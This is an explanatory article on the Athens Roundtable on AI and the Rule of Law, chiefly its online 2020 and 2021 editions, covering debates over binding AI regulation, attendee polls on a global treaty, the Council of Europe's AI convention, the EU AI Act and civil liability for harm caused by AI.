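# The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law Online, 2020–2021

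## What the Athens Roundtable is and why it moved online

The Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law is an annual international meeting on how law should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and how courts and lawyers should use it. Legislators, regulators, judges, lawyers, company executives and academics take part. It first took place near Athens in September 2019 and moved online for its second and third editions, in November 2020 and December 2021. AISTR's *The Athens Roundtable* (2025), a participant's note, puts the seventh edition in London on 4 December 2025.

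The rule of law is the principle that everyone, including governments and companies, must obey public laws that independent courts apply. The definition in a leaflet from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2022), written for a course on AI and the rule of law, also requires equal enforcement and consistency with international human rights. AI can strain the principle outside the courts, when a company or ministry uses a system in ways that existing law barely covers, and inside them, when a judge relies on software that nobody in the courtroom can examine. The 2019 meeting dealt mostly with AI in the courts, while the online editions covered AI regulation more broadly.

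### Founders and aims

Two organisations ran the roundtable in 2021. The Future Society (TFS) is a non-profit, registered in the United States and Europe, that works on AI governance. ELONtech, the European Law Observatory on New Technologies, is an initiative of lawyers and researchers who study how law and technology affect each other. Sources from different years differ on whether there was a third co-founder. *Digital revolution and legal evolution* (Kritikos, 2021), an account of the 2020 edition on a European Parliament blog, names three co-founders: TFS, ELONtech and IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineers' professional body IEEE. *Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2020), by the lawyers' association AEA-EAL, and the Responsible AI Institute's *AI Regulation Must be a Global Effort* name the same three. The wording is nearly identical in all three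 sources, and the institute put it in quotation marks, so they probably copied one text from the organisers and are not independent of each other.

By the next edition, IEEE SA was no longer on the list. The notice from STOA (2021), the European Parliament's technology panel, and the organisers' 2022 briefing on The Athens Roundtable credit only TFS and ELONtech. Neither explains the change, and IEEE SA still co-hosted the 2021 edition. The distinction between founder and partner may have been unclear from the start, because Nicolas Economou, who ran the legal technology company H5, chaired IEEE's law committee and led the law initiative at TFS at the same time. ELONtech's place also changed later. The Future Society's *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* lists TFS as the organiser of the 2023 edition, with many co-hosts.

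According to Kritikos, the mission of The Athens Roundtable in 2020 was to advance a global dialogue on policy, practice, cooperation, training and "evidence-based instruments" for trustworthy AI. These instruments are tools such as standards, certificates and benchmarks, which let a buyer check a claim about a system instead of taking the seller's word. By 2022 the organisers had added joint projects to the roundtable's aims. The President of Greece has been its patron, and it can bring rule-makers together and start projects, but only the institutions that attend can make binding rules.

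### The first meeting, September 2019

The 2019 roundtable took place at the Grand Resort Lagonissi, on the coast outside Athens. Sources disagree about the dates. Bloomberg Law's news report *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019) gives 21–22 September, as does *AI and the rule of law*, a note from the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation that sent two people. *Diver to attend roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2019), from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, gives 20–21 September. The programme, in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2019), runs from 20 to 22 September and explains most of the disagreement. Friday the 20th had only an evening reception and dinner, hosted by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The working sessions took up Saturday and ended at lunchtime on Sunday. COHUBICOL's dates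 would fit a participant who went home on Saturday night; otherwise they are a mistake.

Bloomberg Law counted more than 80 attendees, at least some of whom TFS had invited. For Saturday morning, the organisers had scheduled a half-hour speech by the Greek president, Prokopios Pavlopoulos, then an hour on how courts and law firms already used AI and about two hours on ethical principles. In the afternoon, participants discussed how to put such principles into practice. They split into three groups, on evidence and certification, policy, and education, and each group then had to defend its report through an hour of open discussion.

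Much of this turned on trust, and IEEE had brought a theory of it. Economou, in *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems*, set out four conditions:

- **Effectiveness:** there is evidence that the system does what its users bought it to do.
- **Competence:** the people who operate it have the skill to do so, as with surgeons or pilots.
- **Accountability:** someone can apportion responsibility among those who designed, bought and ran it.
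- **Transparency:** the right people can find out why it produced a given result.

Economou held that the four principles were each necessary and together sufficient for what IEEE called "informed trust". They do seem necessary, but calling them sufficient is a much bolder claim, because a tool could be accurate, well run, explicable and backed by a responsible owner, and still treat people differently on grounds that a society rejects. The first two principles of the Council of Europe's charter on AI in courts, which had its own half-hour in the programme, address this problem. They are respect for fundamental rights and non-discrimination, according to DataEthics' *First European Ethical Charter on AI in Judicial Systems*. In Economou's list, human rights come in mainly under transparency. The organisers allotted fifteen minutes to what the two sets of principles had in common.

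Immediately afterwards, on Monday 23 September, experts from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) were due to meet at the same resort to discuss certifying AI tools for courts. According to the agenda in the Council of Europe's *Putting the principles of the CEPEJ European Ethical Charter* (2019), they were to work through three outlines that IEEE had prepared, on legal research, "predictive justice" and fact-finding, with a view to adoption in June 2020. Economou described this as the launch of a certification project in the context of the roundtable. The Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence in justice systems* describes it more cautiously, as exploring whether a certification mechanism was feasible. The cautious description seems more accurate, since one item on the agenda was still "Labeling or certification?"

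### The legal terms, in one example

The case of Eric Loomis shows what the participants were arguing about. Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a stolen car and evading police. The trial judge cited his high scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison, plus two and a half for a parole violation. ProPublica reported that Loomis objected because the score came from an opaque algorithm and the defence had no direct way to challenge it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge. It held that judges may consider such scores within limits, and stressed that other, independent factors supported Loomis's sentence (ruling reproduced in California Courts, 2024).

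Now suppose that another court wants to buy a tool of this kind.

*Hard law* consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that the court must obey. It includes the constitutional right to due process, on which Loomis relied. *Soft law* consists of principles, guidelines and voluntary standards that no court enforces directly. A European court would do well to consult the CEPEJ charter before buying, but it could ignore the charter without breaking any law.

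*Civil liability* is the duty under private law to compensate someone for harm. If a faulty score keeps a defendant in prison for an extra year, who must compensate them? Economou and Eileen Lach, formerly IEEE's general counsel, asked a similar question in Bloomberg Law's *Four Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems*. They considered the manufacturer, the agency that bought the algorithm, and the people in the courtroom who failed to understand its limits, and answered "nobody, and let the defendant bear the brunt!" The line is polemical, and both had a programme to promote. Economou's company also sold AI to lawyers. But the difficulty is real, because each party can plausibly blame the next.

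*Regulatory compliance* is what an organisation does to meet its legal duties and show that it has met them. For the court, that might mean training judges, keeping records of how they use the scores, and printing the warnings that the Wisconsin justices wanted sentencing courts to see.

A *technical standard* is an agreed specification for checking a product or process. Lach and Economou's article in Bloomberg Law gives a precedent from electronic discovery, the search through documents for evidence in a lawsuit. The US standards institute NIST tested systems for this search between 2007 and 2011 using two measures, precision and recall, which courts came to use. The same measures apply to the reoffending tool. If it flags 100 defendants as high risk and 60 of them reoffend, its precision is 60%. If 80 defendants reoffend in all, including those it didn't flag, its recall is 75%, because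 it caught 60 of the 80. A standard could specify how to measure precision and recall and what minimum to require. It would be harder to apply than in discovery, since a defendant imprisoned because of a high score has little chance to prove the score wrong.

A standard like this is soft law while buyers are free to ignore it. It becomes binding if a statute requires it, and much of the argument at the roundtable has been about when that should happen.

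### AI rules in autumn 2020

By then, several organisations had published AI principles, all of them soft law. The Council of Europe adopted its charter for courts in December 2018. IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design*, the source of Economou's four conditions, in early 2019. That spring, the European Union's expert group on AI published guidelines that define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published principles that governments endorsed. In November 2019, UNESCO's member states told the organisation to draft its own global instrument, as a UNESCO official recounted in the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020).

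Binding law specific to AI was scarce. On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Shortly afterwards the law firm DLA Piper discussed it at a smaller roundtable with H5, IEEE and TFS. According to the firm's summary, *In Europe deployment of AI will be regulated but how* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2020), regulators were still working out whether existing law was enough. Some thought that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already dealt adequately with automated decisions. Participants disagreed on whether to regulate AI across the board or sector by sector, and on what counted as AI. One suggestion was to keep the definition broad but exclude systems that only follow clearly defined "if, then" rules. That exclusion would have mattered to courts, because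 some scores that predict reoffending are little more than weighted checklists.

Nine months later, on 5 November 2020, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) asked much the same question about where the GDPR and the EU's Product Liability Directive might fall short for AI. It wanted any changes to target high-risk uses. An industry body could be expected to prefer narrow rules, but DIGITALEUROPE also pointed to a large group of EU governments that shared this position. The Commission did not propose the EU AI Act until April 2021.

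In autumn 2020, the United States had no general AI statute either. It had local and state rules on particular uses. The Responsible AI Institute cites San Francisco's and Portland's bans on facial recognition and an Illinois law on AI in video job interviews. A court looking to buy a risk-scoring tool then would have found plenty of advice on both sides of the Atlantic.

### The move online and the co-hosts

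The second edition took place on 16 and 17 November 2020, "virtually, from New York", in Kritikos's words. Neither Kritikos nor AEA-EAL says why it moved online, but the pandemic is the obvious reason. The Athens Democracy Forum, which had the same presidential patron, went partly online that autumn because of COVID-19 restrictions, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Call for a more democratic United Nations at Athens Democracy Forum* (2020). The World Bank's *Law, Justice and Development Week 2020* (2020) was a virtual event held the same week as the roundtable.

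Going online shortened the daily schedule and allowed hundreds of people to join from their desks. The 2019 event was for some 80 people and took a day and a half at a resort, with dinners. The notice in NYU School of Law's *The Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2020) lists three and a half hours a day, starting at 11:00 in New York, which is late afternoon in Brussels. It also says that students can register and that practising lawyers can earn credit towards their compulsory training.

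Several institutions lent their names to both online editions. STOA, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, advises the European Parliament on technology and had just launched a centre for AI. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had its drafting mandate and a long-running programme for courts. Its representative said in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021) that the programme had trained about 23,000 judges and other judicial staff. The National Judicial College, an American school for judges, already had experience with online events. EJTN's *International webinar Lessons Learned from Around the World About Managing Courts* (2020) describes a webcast on running courts in a pandemic that the college and EJTN held for more than 1,300 judges in April 2020. The Center on Civil Justice is part of New York University's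 law school.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the EU. It drafts treaties, including one on AI that its members adopted in 2024. Its own announcement lists it as a co-host of the third edition (Council of Europe, 2021), but neither Kritikos nor the Jain Family Institute's *JFI co-hosts international roundtable on AI governance with UNESCO, Future Society* names it among the 2020 co-hosts.

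| Institution | November 2020 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| STOA | Co-host | Co-host |
| UNESCO | Co-host | Co-host |
| National Judicial College | Co-host | Co-host |
| NYU Center on Civil Justice | Co-host | Co-host |
| Council of Europe | Not on the published lists | Co-host |
| IEEE SA | Listed as a founder | Co-host |
| Jain Family Institute | Co-host | Not on the published lists |

The co-host lists for both years end with "others" or "other prominent institutions", so an institution that isn't named may still have been a co-host.

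## The November 2020 edition and the debate over binding AI law

By November 2020 there were many AI principles but very little binding law, and much of the roundtable's second edition was about how to move from principles to law. More than 700 people attended. In polls, some of them voted on how to regulate AI and estimated the chance of a binding global treaty within ten years.

### Sessions and speakers

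The meeting had panels and smaller breakout sessions. The Jain Family Institute, a co-host, lists four topics: the search for a unified framework for governing AI, the future of cooperation and competition in that field, what "trustworthy AI" means to legislators and lawyers, and how to put AI ethics into practice. Kritikos adds that participants reviewed progress on regulators' AI initiatives and examined the most mature standards and certification schemes against real uses of AI, though neither source names the schemes or the uses.

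At least two breakouts dealt with lawyers' own work. "Legal Ethics in the Age of AI", which NYU School of Law recommended to its students, began at 1:15 p.m. New York time on the Monday, at most 75 minutes before the day's programme ended. ELONtech took part in another, on what lawyers can do to reduce bias in AI systems. Anna Kaczyńska, a lawyer who attended and reported for AEA-EAL, found the discussion of online dispute resolution inspiring. The pandemic had made it more common to settle claims this way, for example by mediation over the internet, instead of in a courtroom. AI raises a more serious problem there than in Loomis's case, because a dispute that software helps to settle may never reach a judge.

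Eva Kaili, a Greek member of the European Parliament who chaired STOA, gave opening and closing remarks. The other speakers included Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, and US Representative Yvette Clarke. The Jain Family Institute also lists Google's head of global and regulatory affairs and Microsoft's "Consumer Affairs leadership", by job title only. It does not report what Clarke or the two companies said, though Google and Microsoft had more at stake in binding rules than almost anyone else at the meeting. AEA-EAL counts judges among the participants, but none of these accounts names one, even though a judges' college was among the hosts.

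It is unclear whether anyone was supposed to publish participants' names. In an attendee's account written the following week, the Responsible AI Institute said the Chatham House Rule applied, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The institute left out every name. Yet Kritikos, writing for a co-host two months later, attributed remarks to Kaili and Bildt and linked a full recording. The rule cannot sensibly have covered sessions that a co-host then offered to the public. Most likely it covered only the breakouts or audience comments, and the institute applied it to everything to be safe. As a result, many of the arguments below have no name attached, and readers can't tell who stood to gain from them.

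### From principles to law

Kaili made the most ambitious proposal on record. According to Kritikos, she wanted Europe to lead with a legal framework for human-centric AI similar to the GDPR, along with agreed metrics for ethical AI. The comparison implies a broad and enforceable law, since the GDPR directly binds companies and public bodies across the EU, reaches foreign firms that serve people there, and lets regulators impose fines. Kaili also thought the rule of law would have to mean stopping governments and big corporations from using AI to get at people's sensitive data or manipulate their perceptions. That goes well beyond the usual definition, because it specifies what some of the laws should forbid.

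Bildt's advice was milder. He recommended that the EU work closely with organisations like UNESCO to specify its ethical principles and build "equivalent systems of trust" with its transatlantic partners. Equivalent systems need not be identical, so the United States could have kept its own rules.

Most of the other arguments come from the Responsible AI Institute. Participants generally agreed that governments had to act promptly, because biased applications were already harming people and disrupting democratic processes. There was also a commercial case, since good rules give companies certainty and put competitors on an equal footing. Deciding what kind of rules to write was harder.

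One answer was to regulate AI by risk. Regulators would draw up a taxonomy of risks, then a matrix that sets each use of AI against the harms it could cause and their severity, and then decide how strictly to regulate that use. A program that recommends music might need no regulation. A tool that predicts reoffending for a court would rank near the top, since a mistake can put someone in prison for a year. The weakness is that filling in the matrix requires moral judgements, such as how a wrongful year in prison compares with a thousand unfair loan refusals.

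Four months earlier, Catelijne Muller, president of the AI policy group ALLAI, had suggested a different starting point to CAHAI. The Council of Europe had approved this committee's mandate in September 2019, and it was studying whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) describes Muller's "Question Zero", which is whether people want a particular application at all if it endangers human rights, democracy or the rule of law. AI would face severe restrictions in "red zones" and could develop in green ones. If regulation only scales the precautions to the risk, a court can always buy the tool that predicts reoffending as long as it takes enough precautions, but a court that has to start with Muller's question may have to reject the tool altogether.

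Attendees at the roundtable also wanted technology-neutral wording, so that a law would still apply after the techniques changed. A neutral law would cover any program that scores defendants, whether it was a neural network or a weighted checklist. This seems right, because the defendant has the same complaint in both cases. Neutral wording also avoids much of the argument over what counts as AI, which participants at DLA Piper's smaller roundtable had disagreed about earlier that year.

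Testing was the other main demand, but neutral wording is difficult to test. One panellist complained that most published principles were still aspirational and had to become clear guidance and standards. People would first need to agree on a vocabulary for risk and trust, and on what makes each component of an AI system trustworthy, before they could write benchmarks and build tools to measure compliance. The institute also wanted to certify the people who operate AI, as societies do with pilots and doctors. It even wanted casual users to take something like a driving test, though nobody could enforce this for software that anyone can open in a browser.

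A neutral statute might require the reoffending tool to be "accurate enough for its purpose". An engineer checking this would need to know whether accuracy means precision, recall or something else, for which defendants it should be measured, and what the minimum score is. The usual solution is to keep the statute general and put the numbers in technical standards, which experts can revise without going back to parliament. IEEE's representative made a similar argument in CAHAI, saying that certification must accompany regulation. This arrangement is sensible, but it gives considerable power to standards bodies, including IEEE itself.

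Supporters of a light touch argued that governments could guide businesses and encourage the right mindset without banning technologies. According to the Responsible AI Institute, several countries were already doing this. In CAHAI, the United States similarly argued that respect for human rights should stay at the centre of innovation, but that governments should avoid stifling it. The argument has some force when nobody knows what the technology will look like in five years, since guidance is quicker to correct than a statute. But companies can ignore guidance. A government representative at the roundtable said that AI governance had succeeded in countries with a strong social contract and trust in government. If so, a light touch may work worst where people most need protection.

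Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich had surveyed AI ethics guidelines for CAHAI. According to the Council of Europe, they found that many guidelines converged on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, and that soft law influenced AI development in practice. They also found disagreement about what the principles meant, and only just over half of the soft-law documents mentioned human rights. Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino proposed combining binding and soft law. A binding instrument would contain common principles and some specific provisions, and non-binding instruments would supply the detail for each sector.

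The roundtable's speakers also endorsed a mixture, but in much looser terms. Representatives of the major international organisations wanted the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe to work together more closely and to use everything from self-regulation to hard law. Kritikos reports a consensus that AI must not undermine the rule of law, a position few people at such a meeting would oppose. Speakers also considered "black box" algorithms unacceptable if they might rest on biased data and had no clear chain of accountability. This leaves open whether "unacceptable" means illegal, and how to treat a black box that has passed a test for bias and has an owner who answers for it.

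Other proposals were just as unspecific. Speakers wanted international agreement on red lines for AI in critical domains, but Kritikos lists none. Several regulators asked for "smart" instruments such as ethical impact assessments, but Kritikos does not say who would carry them out or what would happen to a system that failed. The call for more education had a more concrete result. A UNESCO representative later told the Internet Governance Forum that the idea for an AI course for judges came from this meeting.

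### The attendee polls

The Responsible AI Institute published the results of three polls. In one, 74% of attendees called harmonising AI regulation across countries "very important", 24% "somewhat important" and 1% "a bad idea". These figures total 99%, which may be due to rounding.

On the form of regulation, 88% agreed that a combination of regulation and soft law or standards was the best way forward, and 2% opposed any regulation. The institute doesn't report what the other 10% thought. The combined option covered everything from a strict statute with a few supporting standards to a set of voluntary codes with one narrow statute. Kaili and a defender of light-touch regulation could both have chosen it, so the 88% isn't a clear mandate for either position.

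The treaty poll was the most interesting, because events can prove it wrong. Attendees estimated the likelihood of a globally binding treaty on AI in the coming decade. The average follows from multiplying each estimate by the share of people who chose it:

| Estimated chance of a treaty | Share of attendees | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 22.5 points |
| 50% | 44% | 22.0 points |
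| 10% | 18% | 1.8 points |
| "No way!" (counted as 0%) | 13% | 0 points |
| **All answers** | **100%** | **46.3%** |

Overall, attendees put the chance at about 46%. The institute concluded that they thought a harmonised framework "rather unlikely", an odd conclusion given that 69% gave a binding treaty at least even odds.

The average is also less precise than its decimal place implies. There were only four options, so someone who thought the chance was 65% had to choose 50%. If everyone picked the option nearest to their real view, the true average could be anywhere from about 32% to 62%.

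The institute also does not report how many people voted. The 1% result in the harmonisation poll suggests at least 67 votes, because in a smaller poll a single vote would round to 2% or more. With 67 votes, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and with 700 votes about 4. Those margins assume a random sample, but the voters had chosen to attend a two-day meeting on AI and law, and people who think that regulating AI is a waste of time probably stayed away. That would inflate support for regulation and harmonisation. The effect on the treaty forecast is harder to guess, since enthusiasts may be too hopeful about treaties while specialists know how slow they are. The polls therefore do not show what lawyers, governments or the public thought in 2020.

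### The forecast and the Framework Convention on AI

The institute's writer sided with the 90% group and was encouraged by news from the meeting. An unnamed European organisation devoted to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, plainly the Council of Europe, was working on a binding AI treaty and hoped to start negotiations in January 2021. After a tragedy, it had reportedly needed only seven weeks to agree on another treaty.

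Negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty seem to have started in about 2022, a year or so later than the roundtable had heard. In June 2024 David Fairchild, who had led Canada's delegation, described a couple of years of preparatory study followed by a "two-year journey", according to the automated transcript in Digital Watch's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024). The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, called the Framework Convention on AI for short, on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, and Eunews (2024) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU among the first ten signatories.

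The negotiators had argued over how global to make the agreement. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the talks, said on the same panel as Fairchild that one option was a European convention based on the continent's own human rights treaty and court. The other was a text that could attract other countries. Schneider preferred the wider version because most AI systems come from outside Europe, and he was criticized in the media for being too inviting to non-Europeans.

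Mario Hernandez Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, had wanted a specific bill of rights for AI. But some governments refused to accept detailed international rules before they had national ones, and negotiators could keep them involved only by settling for very general principles. Fairchild compared the result to a requirement that every country have a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour or the length of its tail. Digital Watch warns that its transcripts may contain errors, but the three negotiators' accounts are consistent.

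The treaty is looser still on private companies. Each party must address the risks from companies' AI but has some choice about how, so hard law of this kind leaves a government nearly as much room as some soft law does. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations on private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through the EU AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

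As of 23 October 2026, the database showed 21 signatories. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including Albania, the most recent to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Signing only signals an intention to join, and a party takes on the treaty's obligations by ratifying it. Only the EU had done so. The Council of Europe reported that the EU ratified the treaty at a ministerial session in Chișinău on 15 May 2026.

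When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe explained that five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three of its member states. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four had arrived the day after the database's October record, the treaty could not take effect before February 2027.

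This may be the treaty that attendees were predicting. The Council of Europe calls it a "global treaty", and countries from all over the world can join once it is in force. If that is enough to make it global, the optimists need four more ratifications by November 2030. That seems more likely than not because 15 member states have already signed, although there was only one ratification in the first two years.

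But the poll asked about a *globally binding* treaty, which most people would take to mean one that binds most of the world, or at least the main AI powers. The signatures cover 47 states, made up of the EU's 27 members and 20 others, or about a quarter of the UN's membership. Neither China, India nor any African country has signed. Russia took part in CAHAI's meeting in July 2020 but hasn't signed either. The United States has signed but not ratified. On this stricter reading, the evidence so far strongly favors the 13% who said "no way", though four years remain.

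## The December 2021 edition and the questions of liability and compliance

The roundtable met online again on 6 and 7 December 2021. Participants now had a draft law to discuss, the EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April. UNESCO's member states had also adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November. The organisers gave much of the programme to the questions of who compensates people harmed by AI and how a company shows that it obeys the rules.

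### The new rules

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that hosted a debate on the proposed AI Act that November, called the Act a "first-of-its-kind" legal framework. It sets duties according to four categories of risk, which Gabriele Mazzini of the European Commission later explained at an event covered in Diplo's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024). The Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. High-risk uses are legal, but suppliers must test the systems, document them and make sure people can oversee them. Makers of chatbots mainly have to tell users they are dealing with a machine, and makers of spam filters have no new duties.

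The 2021 proposal classified software that estimates a person's risk of reoffending as high-risk, at least when law enforcement used it, but did not ban it. A European agency could therefore still have bought a tool like COMPAS, and Catelijne Muller's "Question Zero" applied only to the short list of banned uses.

This grading resembles the risk matrix that attendees had discussed in November 2020, but the idea did not originate with them, because the Commission's White Paper had suggested a similar approach nine months earlier. The advisory board of STOA, one of the co-hosts, discussed the proposal on 24 June 2021 and welcomed it as timely. According to the European Parliament's *STOA Annual Report 2021* (2022), the board, whose members came from universities, companies and civil society, broadly agreed with the aims but thought that several points needed more reflection.

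The UNESCO Recommendation is soft law. The Marianna V. Vardinoyannis Foundation's *Virtual Round Table* reports that the agency's General Conference adopted it alongside a recommendation on open science. The UNESCO Recommendation calls for governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and such assessments are one of the "smart" instruments that regulators had wanted in 2020. It also states that responsibility must always lie with people or organisations, and that AI systems should not have legal personality. This rules out holding the software itself liable, which would be of little use to a victim because software has no money to pay compensation.

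### Panels and speakers

Nearly everything on record about the 2021 programme comes from announcements. NYU School of Law's *2021 Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2021) lists a four-hour session on the Monday, while ILSA, an international law students' association, advertised two half-days. According to both, participants would hear from the European Commission, the European Parliament, the OECD and other bodies about their work on AI. The standards organisations NIST, IEEE and CEN-CENELEC were to explain the state of AI standards and benchmarks in the United States and Europe. There were also breakout sessions on civil liability, regulatory compliance, and privacy and consumer protection. The organisers wanted company lawyers and compliance officers to attend these, as well as judges and regulators.

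The announcements name only four speakers, three of them from the Council of Europe. Its Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, was to give welcome remarks. Jan Kleijssen, its director for the information society and action against crime, was to join a panel on the EU AI Act and other regulation in Europe and the United States. Patrick Penninckx, the head of its information society department, was due on the panel "AI and Human Rights". The fourth speaker was Peter Schildkraut, a technology lawyer at Arnold & Porter. The firm's notice, *Harmony or Dissonance?* (2021), lists a talk on 7 December about what business should expect from European and American regulation. The talk may have been part of the compliance breakout, though the firm doesn't say so.

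On the opening day, the Council of Europe's *Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and Rule of Law* (2021) repeated all three of its names in the present tense, which makes a late cancellation less likely. The Secretary General's speeches in the Council of Europe's *Speeches 2021* (2021) don't include the roundtable, but the latest entry is dated 3 December, so the list may not have been updated after the event. Pejčinović Burić did speak about regulation at another conference that year. According to the Council of Europe's *Conference on the Importance of the Ethical and Human Rights Aspects*, she said that existing ethical principles lacked oversight mechanisms. She may have repeated this at the roundtable, but that is a guess.

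NYU School of Law also promised that legislators and regulators would take part, and the co-hosts included a parliamentary panel and a judges' college. But these announcements include no names of legislators, regulators or judges. The Athens Roundtable's much fuller 2022 programme lists Elham Tabassi of NIST and Sebastian Hallensleben of CEN-CENELEC on a panel about measuring AI, and judges from Brazil and Tanzania in another session. This is not evidence that any of them spoke in 2021.

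Of these accounts, only STOA's annual report dates from after the event, and it has two sentences on the roundtable. It gives the date as 6 December alone and says the roundtable focused on human rights, international regulation, standards and benchmarking, civil liability and compliance. This follows the advance programme so closely that someone could have written it without attending. Neither the report nor the announcements record any argument made in the sessions, but the problems that the liability and compliance breakouts faced are clear enough from the law at the time.

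### A self-driving car hits a pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving itself through a town at night at 50 km/h. The owner is in the driver's seat looking at a phone, as the manual allows. A pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The software takes a second and a half to recognise a person, then brakes hard.

At that speed the car covers 13.9 metres every second, and it travels 20.8 metres before the brakes are on. If hard braking then slows it by 7 metres per second each second, it needs another 13.8 metres to stop. The total is 34.6 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If the software had needed only half a second, the car would have stopped after 20.7 metres, nine metres short of the pedestrian.

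The pedestrian breaks a hip and loses a year's wages. What they have to prove in court depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of liability | Usual defendant | What the pedestrian must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Owner, carmaker or software supplier | An injury, carelessness by that defendant, and that the carelessness caused the injury |
| Strict | Owner or operator of the car | An injury, and that the operation of the car caused it |
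| Product | Carmaker | An injury, a defect in the car, and that the defect caused the injury |

A fault claim against the owner looks weak, because the owner did what the manual allowed. A claim against the carmaker would require the pedestrian to show that its engineers did something a reasonable company would not have done, such as skipping nighttime tests. The software supplier might reply that its code worked well until the carmaker changed the camera.

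A product claim removes the need to prove carelessness, but then the pedestrian has to prove a defect. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An ordinary human driver needs roughly a second and a half to notice a hazard and brake, so there may be no defect if the court compares the car with a human, but there probably is one if it compares the car with the best rival system on the market. The directive also let a carmaker escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the car, which is a real possibility if it has updated the software every month since. Lawyers disagreed about whether software by itself was a "product".

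Opaque software makes all of this harder. The key fact in the example is the delay of a second and a half, which only the car's logs would show, and the carmaker has those. Even with the logs, an expert who examined the neural network would find no instruction to ignore people in dark coats, because its behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical weights set during training. The expert could replay the scene with a lighter coat or a brighter street and see whether the car braked sooner. That would be good evidence, but it requires the exact version of the software running that night, and the work could cost more than the claim is worth.

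Benes Aldana, president of the National Judicial College, discussed autonomous vehicles at a UNESCO session held in parallel with the roundtable. According to the Internet Governance Forum, Aldana expected judges to struggle with causation and with identifying the responsible party among owners, manufacturers, software developers and data suppliers. Similar concerns remained in April 2024, when Law360's *'Much More Is Coming'* reported that speakers at a Berkeley symposium predicted a wave of lawsuits that would leave courts to analyse companies' "black box" algorithms.

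Strict liability avoids most of the problem. Under it, a party can be liable "despite the absence of fault", in the words of a draft text in Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)*, a record of one legislator's work. The pedestrian only has to show that the car hit them, and nobody needs to examine the software. Germany and France already have similar rules for road accidents, backed by compulsory insurance. A pedestrian there would probably be paid fairly soon, and the insurer could then make a claim against the carmaker. So the self-driving car, the standard example in these debates, is one of the easier cases. Aldana also mentioned AI that misses a diagnosis, a case in which the patient usually has to prove somebody's fault.

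### What the European Parliament wanted and what the EU adopted

The European Parliament had already proposed an answer. eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* describes draft reports on AI that Parliament's committees discussed in May and June 2020, including one on civil liability by Axel Voss, a German conservative. On 20 October, almost four weeks before the roundtable's first online edition, the full Parliament adopted the resolution on civil liability by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Parliament cannot formally propose EU legislation, so the resolution asked the Commission to propose a law and attached a draft.

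Under the draft, operators of high-risk AI would have been strictly liable for harm to life, health or property, as CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* explains. "Operator" covered both the person who decides to use the system and benefits from it, here the car's owner, and whoever keeps control of the technology in the background, which could be a carmaker that sends out updates and runs the supporting data service. The pedestrian could have claimed the full amount from either, up to a cap, and left the two to divide the cost. Neither could have avoided liability by proving that it had been careful.

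For AI outside the high-risk list, Parliament wanted to keep liability based on fault but reverse the burden of proof. The victim would have to show that the system caused the harm, and the operator would have to show that it had chosen, run and monitored the system with due care. Claims against manufacturers would have stayed under the Product Liability Directive. Parliament thought the directive had worked well for over 30 years but needed revising for digital products.

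The main objection to this plan is that strict liability makes a car's owner answer for an engineer's mistake, since the owner has no influence over how the software recognises pedestrians. The usual reply is that the owner's insurer pays and is much better placed than an injured pedestrian to pursue the carmaker. This reply is convincing for cars, but less so for a small clinic that rents a diagnostic tool and can't find an insurer.

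The Commission was still collecting opinions on civil liability and AI when the liability breakout took place in December 2021. IEU Monitoring's *November* (2021), a digest of EU news, lists a response to the Commission's consultation from CCIA, a technology trade association, dated ten days after the roundtable ended. None of the accounts of the roundtable connects the breakout with what the Commission did next.

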